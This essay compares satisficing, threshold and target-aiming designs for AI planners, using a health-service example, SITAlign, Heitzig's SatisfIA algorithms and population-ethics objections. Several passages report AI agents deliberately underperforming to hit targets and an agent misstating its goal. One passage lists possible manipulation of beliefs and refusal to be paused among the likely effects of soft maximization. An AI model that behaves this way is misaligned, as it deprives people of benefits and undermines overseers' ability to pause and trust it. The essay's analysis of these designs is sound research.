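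A designer can get welfare gains that add no side effects, without the collapse, by ranking welfare lower among the tie-breakers. Suppose the planner first narrows the acceptable plans to those with the lowest side-effect score, then picks the one with the most welfare. If the plans for 1,000 and 1,001 life-years have a side-effect score of 5 and the plan for 1,300 has a score of 6, it chooses 1,001. It gains the one life-year that adds no side effects and forgoes the other 299. This works only if side-effect scores are coarse enough for plans to tie. On a fine scale, plans would almost never tie, so welfare would almost never affect the choice.

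In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell applies "good enough" to the burden on the agent instead of to the outcome. Under what he calls constrained maximizing, an act is permissible if no alternative would do more good at a burden that is either acceptable or no greater than the act's own. The burden is willpower, which has no obvious counterpart in a planning system, but a budget could take its place. The planner would then have to choose a plan that yields 1,300 units of welfare over one that yields 1,000 if they cost the same. It could decline the 1,300 plan only if that plan both cost more than the 1,000 plan and exceeded the budget. This planner would take every free gain it knows of, and how much it spends, instead of how much welfare it produces, would determine when it has done enough.

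### When no plan reaches the aspiration

In an epidemic year, the planner's best options may be 600 and 601 life-years. The acceptance rule alone permits neither option, nor doing nothing, so the planner needs a fallback.

When no option is good enough, the usual proposal in moral philosophy is to maximize. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) gives a formulation from the philosopher Ben Bradley, a critic of satisficing views: an act is right if and only if its utility is at least some number n or it maximizes utility. Chappell mentions the same fallback. Applied to expected welfare with n = A, Bradley's rule permits exactly the plans that maximize min(E[W], A), the first of the two formulas above. In the epidemic year, the planner must choose 601.

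In Simon's account, aspiration levels fall when good options are scarce, which suggests lowering the aspiration level A instead. If A drops to 600, the planner may choose either plan, so the extra life-year becomes optional in the year when the region is worst off.

Armstrong describes a third possibility as part of many people's intuitive picture of a satisficer, in which the agent accepts missing its goal if it can't reach it without messing up the outside world. This is sensible for a machine that makes paperclips. But a health planner that gave up for the year because it couldn't reach 1,000 would forgo 601 life-years, so maximizing seems clearly the best of the three fallbacks for the running example.

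### Absolute and comparative thresholds

So far, "good enough" has meant reaching a fixed total. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), distinguishes this absolute-level satisficing from comparative satisficing, on which an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best one the agent could bring about. In Tucker's example of comparative satisficing, the threshold is 90% of the best option's value. If the best option is worth 100, one worth 92 passes and one worth 50 fails.

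With an aspiration of 1,000 and maximizing as the fallback, an absolute rule compares as follows with a rule that accepts any plan worth at least 95% of the best:

| Plans available | Absolute rule permits | 95% rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 601 | 601 only | Either |
| 960 and 1,001 | 1,001 only | Either |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | Either | Either |
| 1,000 and 1,300 | Either | 1,300 only |

Absolute-level and comparative satisficing set the same threshold when the best plan is worth about 1,053 life-years, since 95% of that is 1,000. Hurka points out that in other cases either rule can demand more than the other. If the situation is far below the absolute threshold and will stay below it, absolute-level satisficing requires the agent to do everything it can, while comparative satisficing requires less. If the situation is already above the absolute threshold, only comparative satisficing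 requires the agent to do more.

The first row shows what a comparative rule means for small gains. Suppose the planner can have W life-years or W + 1. The 95% rule permits the smaller total if

W ≥ 0.95 × (W + 1),

which is true for every W from 19 upwards. Below 19, one life-year is more than 5% of the better total and no longer counts as a small gain in any useful sense. At every level where it is small, the planner may pass it up, and this holds for a region with 20 life-years as much as for one with ten billion. The absolute rule at least confines its indifference to regions that have reached the aspiration.

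Hurka also describes the comparative requirement as a requirement to make some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement available. This version treats the small gain better, but it requires a gain of one life-year only when no much larger improvement is available. If the region will get 600 life-years by default and the only possible improvement is to 601, a planner that does nothing makes none of the available improvement and so fails the requirement. But if the planner could raise the total to 700, it need only secure 95 of the extra 100 life-years, so it may stop at 699.

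The second comparative rule that Rogers lists from Bradley replaces the percentage with a fixed distance. An act is right if its utility is no more than n below that of the best alternative. With n at 50, the planner may ignore one life-year at any total, including the negative totals that some measures of welfare allow. Under the percentage rule, no plan passes when the best available total is negative. If that total is −1,000, for example, a plan would have to reach 95% of it, which is −950.

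Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for pleasure and pain because it would let someone relieve only part of another person's intense pain when they could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. The objection seems just as strong for a health planner. However, a comparative test can be a useful addition to an absolute one, and Tucker describes a hybrid that requires an option to pass both. A planner with an aspiration of 1,000 life-years and a 95% comparative test could not choose 1,000 when 1,300 were available, but could still choose 1,000 over 1,001. This addresses the worry that indifference to one surplus life-year leads to indifference to hundreds.

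### A version for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds of this kind to language models. People want several things from a chatbot's reply, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers often train a separate reward model to score each. They commonly maximize a weighted sum of the scores. The paper's method, SITAlign, maximizes one score and only requires the others to reach set levels.

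A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and SITAlign intervenes at each one without retraining the model. It takes ten candidate tokens and estimates, for each, the scores that the finished reply would get, using sample continuations from existing models. With one constraint, it then looks for the probabilities over next tokens that

maximize E[helpfulness] − β₁ × (distance from the original model's probabilities),

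subject to E[harmlessness] ≥ β₂.

Here β₁ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its usual way of writing, and β₂ is the threshold. The solution multiplies each token's original probability by

exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β₁)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ acts as a price on harmlessness. When expected harmlessness is above the threshold with room to spare, λ is zero, so a token gets no credit for making the reply more harmless still. Finding λ exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation that one can compute in a single step.

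In effect, SITAlign combines an acceptance rule for harmlessness with a tie-breaker that maximizes helpfulness. The method will trade away surplus harmlessness for more helpfulness, which goes further than being indifferent to the surplus. A health planner built the same way might minimize spending subject to an expected 1,000 life-years. Given a plan expected to yield 1,300, it would look for ways to spend less by giving up the extra 300. It would cancel the Thursday van route to save even a dollar, provided the plan still met the 1,000 life-year requirement.

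The thresholds also apply to averages. In one experiment, harmlessness is scored from −36 to 0, and the threshold is −12. An agent that is equally likely to give a reply scoring −4 or one scoring −20 averages −12 and passes, although the second reply is well below the threshold.

The researchers chose −12 as the harmlessness threshold after a preliminary test. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying safety, generated replies with the small model Zephyr-7B-β, and had GPT-4 judge which replies were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, and the researchers conclude that a threshold is sufficient. The test is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't show that extra harmlessness above the threshold has no value. GPT-4 still judged up to a tenth of the replies above the threshold harmful, and the share of harmless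 replies rose with the score.

The main experiments covered three pairs of goals:

| Dataset | Model | Score to maximize | Score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's replies with a baseline model's. The researchers set the thresholds to give a win-tie rate of 50% on the second goal, meaning that half of the replies did at least as well as the baseline's. "Good enough" harmlessness therefore still allowed replies to do worse than the baseline's on half of the prompts.

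SITAlign beat MOD, a leading method that maximizes a weighted sum, on the first goal in all three experiments. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 10% higher in the experiment with humour. MOD did better on the second goal. Raising SITAlign's thresholds improved results on the second goal until they levelled off, but reduced helpfulness.

These results fit SITAlign's design, which gives up harmlessness above the threshold to gain helpfulness. They are weaker evidence that thresholds work better than weighted sums, because MOD with less weight on harmlessness would presumably also have produced more helpful and less harmless replies. A fairer test would compare the two methods' helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness.

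## Agents that aim at a target and treat more as a miss

A target-aiming agent tries to make expected welfare equal A, so a forecast of 1,001 life-years is a miss, just as a forecast of 999 is. Under the earlier designs, the health planner may ignore the 1,001st life-year or trade it for something else, but it has no reason to avoid a surplus as such.

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has produced a well-developed family of such agents. It grew out of work that he and an intern began in 2023 on agents that don't maximize an objective function. The project calls its approach "fundamentally different" from satisficing. It says a satisficer still has an objective function that it would be better to increase, but stops short of the maximum because the function leaves out some of the downsides of getting there. SatisfIA's agents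 have no such function. Instead, users specify a range for some quantity, such as global warming of between zero and two degrees, with no drop in global GDP.

Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, makes explicit the same assumption that more of the metric need not be better. The metric could be a client's body mass or the position of the agent's right thumb. A target suits such quantities, since a patient who should weigh 70 kilograms gains nothing by weighing 71. It doesn't suit healthy life-years, because more of them is better. But the algorithm doesn't depend on what the metric measures, so it will run just as well if a designer gives the planner a target of 1,000 life-years.

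### How the agent hits its target

The simplest agent tries to make the expected total of its metric equal a given value. One crude way is to toss a weighted coin once to choose between the highest and lowest totals it can achieve. If the planner could secure anything from 0 to 1,300 life-years, it could aim for 1,300 with probability 10/13 and 0 with probability 3/13, making the expected total exactly 1,000. Heitzig calls this approach catastrophic for safety. A system tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

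His algorithm looks for more moderate actions. The agent has a model that predicts, with probabilities, how each action changes the state of the world. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the lowest and highest expected totals still possible after each action. These two numbers are the ends of the action's feasibility interval.
2. It gives each action an aspiration of its own. This is the current aspiration E if E lies inside the action's interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
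3. It picks an under-achieving action, whose aspiration E₋ is no higher than E, and an over-achieving action, whose aspiration E₊ is no lower.
4. It takes the over-achieving action with probability p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋), and the under-achieving one otherwise. (If both aspirations equal E, any probability will do.)
5. It observes the new state and sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's interval. If the chosen action's aspiration was a quarter of the way up its interval, the new one is a quarter of the way up too.

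Heitzig's example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of not getting there before closing time. At the market it can buy either three apples or six. The robot's aspiration is 2.5 apples.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Action's aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |
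| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates. It walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6, and then buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it picks staying at home and public transport instead, it always takes public transport, because that action's aspiration is already 2.5. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, if it reaches the market. It does this by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so the average is again 2.5.

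Heitzig proves that the expected total equals the aspiration if the model's predictions are correct and the initial aspiration lies within the initial state's feasibility interval. The second condition is unavoidable for any method, because no behaviour has an expected total outside that interval. Heitzig also assumes that the agent can fully observe the state, that the number of states is finite, and that the world never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the final states. At each step, p makes the two candidates average out at E, and the rescaling in step 5 preserves averages because it is linear.

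The guarantee covers only the average. The robot comes home with zero, three or six apples, never 2.5. Heitzig thinks this is fine for a weekly errand, where deviations should roughly cancel over many weeks.

### The cancelled life-year

Now give the health planner a target of 1,000 and two plans, worth 990 and 1,010 life-years. Each misses by ten, so the planner chooses between them with equal probability. Then somebody finds a free improvement to the better plan, which raises it to 1,011. The formula in step 4 gives

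p = (1,000 − 990) / (1,011 − 990) = 10/21,

or about 48%. The expected total is 990 + (10/21) × 21, which is still 1,000.

The person who could gain the extra year now has a 10/21 chance of getting it. But the planner has made the better plan slightly less likely, so the people who depended on its other 20 life-years lose 20 × (1/2 − 10/21) = 10/21 of a life-year in expectation, which exactly cancels the expected gain.

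The same thing happens with other pairs of plans:

| Plans available | Chance of the better plan | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 990 and 1,010 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 990 and 1,011 | 10/21 | 1,000 |
| 991 and 1,011 | 9/20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 990 and 1,001 | 10/11 | 1,000 |
| 0 and 1,001 | 1,000/1,001 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 and 1,001 on offer, an acceptance rule permits either, while the target-aiming planner always takes 1,000. The last two rows are worse. To remove one expected life-year from a forecast of 1,001, the planner may accept a 1-in-11 chance of dropping to 990, or a 1-in-1,001 chance of a year with no health service at all. The basic algorithm leaves the choice of the under-achieving action open, so it doesn't rule out the second option. (The project means to fill this gap with safety criteria.)

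The planner will also cancel a gain of any size. If its usual plan yields 1,300 life-years, it does worse on purpose to bring the expected total down to 1,000.

In one of the project's own examples, from Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, an agent has to come home with fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it had sixteen on the last day, it would eat two to get back to fourteen, which is harmless with apples.

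The planner offsets the expected benefit of good luck but doesn't undo the luck when it comes. Suppose the weather has an even chance of adding ten life-years, whatever the planner does. The planner counts the expected five in advance and aims to secure 995 by its own work, for an expected total of 1,000. The year ends at 1,005 or 995, and if the extra ten arrive, the planner doesn't try to take them back.

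A target-aiming agent that doesn't randomize can respond even more perversely to a small gain. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) describes policies that receive a requested total and should choose an action whose expected total is close to it. A target counts as feasible only if some action's value matches it or comes arbitrarily close. If the only plans are worth 990 and 1,010, a target of 1,000 is infeasible, and a planner that takes the nearest plan has a tie. If the better plan is then improved to help one more person, its value rises to 1,011 and the planner chooses the plan worth 990, so the region would do worse because of the improvement.

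### Ranges and sets instead of a single value

A designer can loosen the target by replacing the single value with an aspiration interval, say 980 to 1,020. Forecasts of 1,000 and 1,001 life-years then meet the goal equally well, and the goal permits gaining a life-year as readily as losing one.

Whether the agent behaves that way depends on the algorithm. Heitzig's first version for intervals balances its two candidate actions around the middle of the target range. If the plans have fixed totals of 990 and 1,010, the planner still mixes them to average exactly 1,000, and adding a life-year to the better plan still lowers its chance of being chosen to 10/21. The planner has more freedom only when plans can be adjusted later in the year, because the possible totals of several plans can then cover the whole target range.

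The agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) does better here. It picks one action freely and gives it the highest probability that the range allows, mixing in a counteracting action only as much as necessary. If it picks the 1,010 plan, it follows that plan with certainty, and it does the same when the plan improves to 1,011. It is therefore indifferent among outcomes inside the range.

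At the upper edge, the planner starts cancelling gains again. If the free choice yields 1,021 and the counteracting plan yields 990, the planner takes the free choice with probability 30/31, which keeps the expected total at 1,020. If the free choice yields 1,022 instead, that probability falls to 30/32.

One remedy is to remove the upper edge by having the range run from 1,000 to the highest expected total the planner could achieve. The goal then amounts to "at least 1,000". Dima and colleagues note that an agent with this goal starts out as a kind of satisficer but can acquire an upper limit along the way. This can happen because of how the algorithm carries the range from one state to the next.

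For example, suppose the winter is equally likely to be mild or severe. The planner can secure between 700 and 1,500 life-years in a mild winter and between 700 and 1,100 in a severe one. Before it knows which winter it will face, it can achieve an expected total between 700 and 1,300, and its target range is 1,000 to 1,300. The middle of that range, 1,150, is three quarters of the way up the feasible interval. The algorithm therefore centres each winter's new range three quarters of the way up that winter's feasible interval, at 1,300 for the mild winter and 1,000 for the severe one. It keeps the old width if that fits and shrinks the range if not, which gives 1,150 to 1,450 for the mild winter and 900 to 1,100 for the severe one.

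So in a mild winter the planner would treat 1,500 life-years as a miss, although its designer only asked for at least 1,000. Dima and colleagues mention a fix for a single metric. The algorithm can rescale both ends of the range separately, giving 1,100 to 1,500 in the mild winter, so that the best possible result stays acceptable. They say the fix doesn't work with several metrics.

The paper is mainly about tasks with several metrics. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains all the acceptable combinations of expected totals. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to buy ten apples or oranges for at most a euro apiece. The set has to be convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. A health planner's set might require at least 1,000 life-years for at most €50 million. It could also allow the planner, for example, to spend another €20,000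 for each life-year above 1,000. That would make a costly gain permissible, though the planner would still have no reason to pursue it.

The feasible totals form an interval for one metric and a polygon for two, and the shapes become hard to handle as the number of metrics grows. The algorithm therefore works inside a simpler shape, such as a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. Its corners are the expected totals of reference policies, which number one more than the metrics. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks its aspiration set to fit inside the corresponding shape. As long as the initial set overlaps the initial shape and the model is correct, the expected totals end up within that initial set.

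The method needs only modest computation. Once the agent has the reference policies, preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, and the time for each decision grows polynomially with the number of metrics. The researchers could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, using random environments with ten time steps and two actions per state. On average, the method tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies for d metrics, so fewer than 17 for eight. These results support the claim that the method is practical, at least when the agent already has a good model. The simulations did not compare the agent's behaviour with a maximizer's.

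### Learning to hit a target

A real planner would have to learn much of what the algorithm assumes it already knows. Heitzig and his intern started with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect after each action. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In their aspiration-based version, the agent chooses an action whose estimate equals the target, or mixes two actions so that their estimates average to the target.

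They first tried fixing how far the agent should aim between the worst and best actions at every step, as a fraction λ. But λ didn't reliably determine the overall result. In one small example the expected total was 20λ², so an agent that aimed halfway at each step got 5 out of a possible 20. They then gave the agent a target for the whole task and had it work out how much of it remained after each step.

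The simplest way for an agent to aim at a target is to subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. This can leave a remainder the agent cannot reach. In one example, the target is 10 and the first step gives a reward of either 15 or 1, with equal probability. If the reward is 15, the agent would need to lose 5 to hit the target, which it cannot do, so it finishes with 15. If the reward is 1, it collects another 9 and finishes with 10. The average total is 12.5.

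Rescaling the target, as in step 5 of the planning algorithm, avoids this problem in theory, but it needs accurate estimates, and the agents' early estimates were too low. When the agents chose repeatedly between slot machines with different payouts, they at first took the best-paying machines whatever their target was, and overshot. Later in training they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each round. A health planner that behaved this way would save as many people as it could in spring, then turn down improvements in autumn.

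A maximizing agent can choose well with poor estimates as long as it ranks the best action first, but an agent that aims at a target needs accurate estimates. If the planner underestimates every plan by 5%, it will aim for 1,000 life-years and secure about 1,053. That error benefits the region, but an overestimate would lead to lost lives. The learning agents showed promise on the slot machines but fell short in more complex settings, and the project switched to planning with a given model.

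Heitzig describes an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that was instructed to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximize it. The agent often overlooked the second instruction and told people that it was trying to maximize. An agent's description of its goal is weak evidence of how it makes choices, but Heitzig remains sceptical of any system whose decision rule is learned rather than hard-coded.

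### From targets to soft maximization

Heitzig's more recent papers don't give the agent a fixed target. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should softly maximize a measure of human power, defined as people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. Soft maximization generally means choosing better options more often, without always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the measure further so that it penalizes inequality and risk.

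Suppose the health planner softly maximized life-years instead, and each extra life-year multiplied a plan's odds of being chosen by 1.1. It would choose a plan with 1,001 life-years over one with 1,000 about 52% of the time. Improving a plan would make this planner more likely to choose it, whereas improving the better plan made the target-aiming planner less likely to choose it.

The new objective concerns power instead of welfare, but another year of good health presumably helps a person attain their goals, so it should have some value under this objective. Because more is again better, the agent also regains some of a maximizer's incentives. The 2025 paper lists possible manipulation of people's beliefs and occasional refusal to be paused among the likely effects, and calls for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail.

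### Aspirations that move with experience

The planner's target or threshold can change from 1,000. In Simon's account it moves with experience, and the same idea appears in later theories of choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, model people who judge options by how similar choices turned out in the past. Their model requires a default value, which they also interpret as the person's aspiration level.

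Suppose the planner moves A towards its latest result by 20% of the gap each year, and the region keeps securing 1,100 life-years. Then A goes from 1,000 to 1,020, 1,036 and 1,049. After n updates,

A = 1,100 − 100 × 0.8ⁿ,

which gets ever closer to 1,100 without reaching it. So the planner always has enough by its current standard, but the surplus shrinks towards nothing.

How soon small gains matter again depends on the design. For the capped planner, who values an extra life-year at roughly the chance of falling short of A, a forecast of 1,100 with a standard deviation of 20 gives these values:

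| Updates | Aspiration | Surplus | Value of one more life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 1,020 | 80 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 1,036 | 64 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 1,049 | 51 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1,079 | 21 | 0.15 |
| 21 | 1,099 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The agent starts to give the gain substantial weight after about seven updates, when the surplus is roughly as large as the uncertainty. In the long run, it values the gain half as much as a linear maximizer does.

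Under an acceptance rule, the planner's treatment of losses changes first. After 21 updates the surplus is less than one life-year, so the planner can no longer accept a drop from 1,100 to 1,099. It still doesn't have to go from 1,100 to 1,101. But if it happens to reach 1,101 and stays there, the aspiration level A will rise too, and the rule will eventually protect that life-year as well.

This undermines the claim that the agent ever has enough in an absolute sense. A total of 1,050 is more than enough in the first year but too little after the fourth update, when A reaches 1,059, though nobody's needs have changed. The standard also falls after a disaster. An epidemic year of 600 life-years would lower A from 1,049 to about 959. Keeping A high has its own drawback, since *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that an agent's exploration doesn't settle when its satisfaction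 level is too high.

Under a stricter rule, the small gain determines whether the agent succeeds each year. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation* mentions a project manager who tries to surpass last year's performance. If a health planner with that goal had secured 1,100 the year before, it would fail at 1,100 and succeed at 1,101. It would then need to exceed 1,101 the following year.

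An aspiration can also fall after the agent overshoots it. In the apple example, the household uses about 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so it sets the robot's target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number still in stock. Each extra apple left over lowers the next week's target by one. This makes sense because apples keep and the household can eat only so many. If a planner with a yearly target of 1,000 life-years adjusted it this way, it would aim for 999 after a year of 1,001, and one person would lose the life-year that another had gained.

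Learning from experience may not correct the target-aiming planner either. If it aims at 1,000 and hits it, the gap between A and its latest result is zero, so A doesn't change. The region would keep getting 1,000 life-years a year when it could have had 1,300, because none of the planner's own results would raise the target.

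## What the aspiration is measured on

So far the planner's aspiration has covered one region for one year. The designer could also apply it to the welfare of the whole world, to what the planner adds, to each patient separately, or to a single assigned job. The choice determines whose good fortune can leave the planner no reason to help a particular patient. The comparisons below mostly use capped utility, so that only what is measured changes.

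### The whole world's welfare

An impersonal aggregate objective counts everybody, so the obvious choice is to set the aspiration on everybody's total welfare. Let B be the welfare of all the people the planner can't affect, w the welfare it controls, and A the aspiration level. The planner's utility is then min(B + w, A), so another life-year counts only while B + w is below A. Suppose A is a million life-years. If B is 999,500, the first 500 life-years the planner adds count and the rest don't. If B is a million, none of the life-years it gives its patients count, however sick they are.

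This is background dependence, meaning that the value of helping someone depends on how well off other people are, including people the planner will never meet. If the total covers all of history, B includes the dead, so a discovery that the ancient Egyptians lived longer and happier lives than previously thought could leave the planner with no reason to vaccinate a child.

Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. They first raised it against average utilitarianism, the view that a population is better the higher its average welfare. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) traces the objection to Jefferson McMahan and credits Derek Parfit with adding the Egyptian example. *Problems of Population Theory* (McMahan 1981) points out that if the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether to have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone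 Age and how well off they were.

He also shows how counting the dead can reverse a choice. Suppose 10,000 living people have a welfare of 1 each, and one can add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. The smaller group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. But if the average also includes a million people from the recent past who had a welfare of 1, the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05, though nothing has changed for anyone living or about to live.

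A ranking that avoids this is separable, meaning that adding the same unaffected people to both options never changes which is better. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, writes the condition as

A is at least as good as B if and only if A ⊕ C is at least as good as B ⊕ C,

where A, B and C are outcomes and ⊕ combines the events of two outcomes into one. A plain total satisfies the condition because C adds the same amount to both sides. A capped total doesn't. With an aspiration of 1,000 and nobody else in the picture, the planner prefers 600 life-years to 500. If people elsewhere already have 500, both options reach 1,000 and the preference disappears.

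When outcomes are uncertain, welfare elsewhere can reverse the planner's preference. Suppose utility is capped at 1,000 life-years, and the planner can secure 400 life-years or take an even chance of 1,000 or none. If there are no life-years elsewhere, the planner prefers the gamble, which has an expected capped utility of 500. If there are 600 elsewhere, the sure option brings the total to exactly 1,000, while the gamble is worth the average of 1,000 and 600, or 800. The planner now prefers the sure option because of the welfare of people the choice does not affect.

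Choosing a different A won't fix this in general. Tarsney and colleagues note that full separability, together with some other plausible assumptions, leads to additive views, which assign a value to each person's welfare and sum those values. A view that caps the total is not additive in this sense.

### Can the background be made harmless?

The best reply I know of accepts background dependence and tries to confine it to unusual cases. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Tarsney, proposes that experiences of any one kind add less and less value as near-copies accumulate, up to a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, value rises in almost a straight line, so the background hardly matters. One of its suggested curves is

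x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10),

which has a ceiling of 1 and, halfway up, departs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000.

If the health planner used this curve with x equal to total life-years divided by 1,000, one more life-year would have these values, relative to its value for a linear maximizer:

| Total life-years, background included | Value of one more |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
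| 1,500 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 |

The reply works very well at 500, but the designer expects the planner to reach the aspiration level A, and beyond A the curve is almost as flat as a cap. The reply would help only if the designer set A so high that the total never came near it, and then the planner would behave like a linear maximizer anyway.

Forethought's other defence is that distant lives matter only if they resemble the ones at stake. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it seems natural to consider that when deciding whether to create another. That may be right for choosing which new lives to create, but a health service mostly gives similar people similar things, and treating a child's measles is no less urgent because many children like her have recovered.

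An infinite universe makes the problem worse. On the simplest version of the view, if infinitely many good experiences of one kind already exist, another adds nothing. Forethought concedes that no improvement counts in a world where every kind has reached its limit, and that this "may well be the world we live in". A reader commenting on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* argues that on more separable views one can at least still call a local change good. Forethought leans towards a version that gives the extra experience an infinitesimal value, above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. That value would decide between otherwise equal options, but any consideration of ordinary size would outweigh it, including the price of fuel for the van if the planner's utility counted fuel.

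Wilkinson also shows that requiring separability for every pair of risky options contradicts two principles that seem even harder to give up. One is that "better than" is transitive. The other is stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Wilkinson therefore defends separability only where the background is statistically independent of the agent's options, as ancient Egypt normally is.

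Even this weaker principle commits someone who wants Egypt to be irrelevant to nearly all the verdicts of a linear maximizer, including its willingness to give up a sure rescue for a tiny chance of a vast one. Suppose an agent must choose between a small sure benefit and a long shot with a higher expected value. If the agent is uncertain enough about the background, adding that background to both options gives the long shot the better chance of reaching every level, so it dominates. And if the background shouldn't affect the choice, the long shot must be better without it too. A planner with capped utility avoids this conclusion only by rejecting strict stochastic dominance, since it sees no improvement in moving probability from 1,000 life-years to 1,001. Wilkinson considers utility functions with flat stretches implausible for this reason.

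### Narrowing the total

A designer might try to exclude the Egyptians by counting fewer people. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, does something similar for average utilitarianism by averaging the welfare of the people born in each period and then adding the averages, so that a new life is compared only with its contemporaries. Tarsney and colleagues answer that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to care how well the Egyptians were living.

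The planner's regional, one-year total has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A good year in the south of the region can still take away the planner's reason to help a patient in the north. Tarsney and colleagues allow that some dependence on other people is reasonable. For example, one might object to inequality between members of the same political community, and patients who share a health service could plausibly have a similar claim on each other. But a concern for inequality would strengthen the northern patient's claim when the south does well, whereas the aspiration weakens it.

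Group totals also depend on where the boundaries lie. In Tarsney and colleagues' example against Grill, three people have welfare levels of 11, 21 and 31, and the person at 21 is born in the same period as the person at 31. Moving that birth to the other period while making all three people worse off by 1 raises both periods' averages, from 26 to 30 and from 11 to 15. Something similar could happen to the planner. Suppose two neighbouring regions, each with an aspiration of 1,000 life-years, secure 1,150 and 900. Everyone's health then gets 2% worse, and officials redraw the border so that each region has half the total. Both regions now have about 1,004 life-years, so the planner no longer has a shortfall to fix.

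### The agent's own contribution

The aspiration could instead apply only to the welfare that the planner itself brings about. The Egyptians' welfare would then not count toward it, since the planner did nothing for them, and neither would gains in a good year that its work did not cause. But the planner's objective would no longer be impersonal, because it would depend on who brought the welfare about.

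Suppose two planners, East and West, each aim to contribute 1,000 life-years. East has already contributed 1,000 and West only 600. A village on the border needs a van, which would bring it one life-year, and either planner could send one at the same cost. Only West has a motive to send it, because East has done its share. If West's last van breaks down, the village goes without, even though its need is the same and East has an idle van. For a human volunteer, a share limits how much of her own life she has to give up, but it's hard to see what East gives up by sending an idle van.

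The designer also has to define what counts as a contribution. If it is the life-years that the planner's own vans deliver, West can get closer to 1,000 by taking over villages that a charity would have served anyway, without making anyone healthier.

Counting only the difference the planner makes removes that incentive. But when helpers back each other up, the count can be absurdly low. If the planner and the charity would each have covered for the other, neither made a difference, as with George and the scientist who would have replaced him. West could work all year and still have a contribution of zero, so it would keep looking for work that would not get done without it.

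### A floor for each person

The planner could also apply a threshold of "enough" to each person. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally about distribution is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. Roger Crisp later proposed giving priority to people below the threshold at which compassion for them stops being appropriate, unless the benefits at stake are trivial. Paula Casal, a critic, separated the claim that it is important for people to reach the threshold from the claim that distribution above it doesn't matter, and one can accept the first claim without the second.

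Suppose the planner scores the welfare of a hundred residents of one district. Ninety-nine of them stand at 20 and one woman stands at 4. The floor is 10, and the aspiration for the district's total is 1,500. The total is

99 × 20 + 4 = 1,984,

so a planner whose utility is capped at 1,500 has 484 points to spare and no reason to help her. It would be just as satisfied if she fell to zero.

One way to use the floor is to add up how far people fall below it. The woman's shortfall is 6 and everyone else's is zero. Another is to count the people who have reached it, currently 99. Shortfalls amount to capped utility applied person by person, and headcounts to step utility applied in the same way. The three planners see different reasons to act:

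| Change | Total capped at 1,500 | Headcount | Shortfall | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman rises from 4 to 5 | No gain | No gain | Gain of 1 | +1 |
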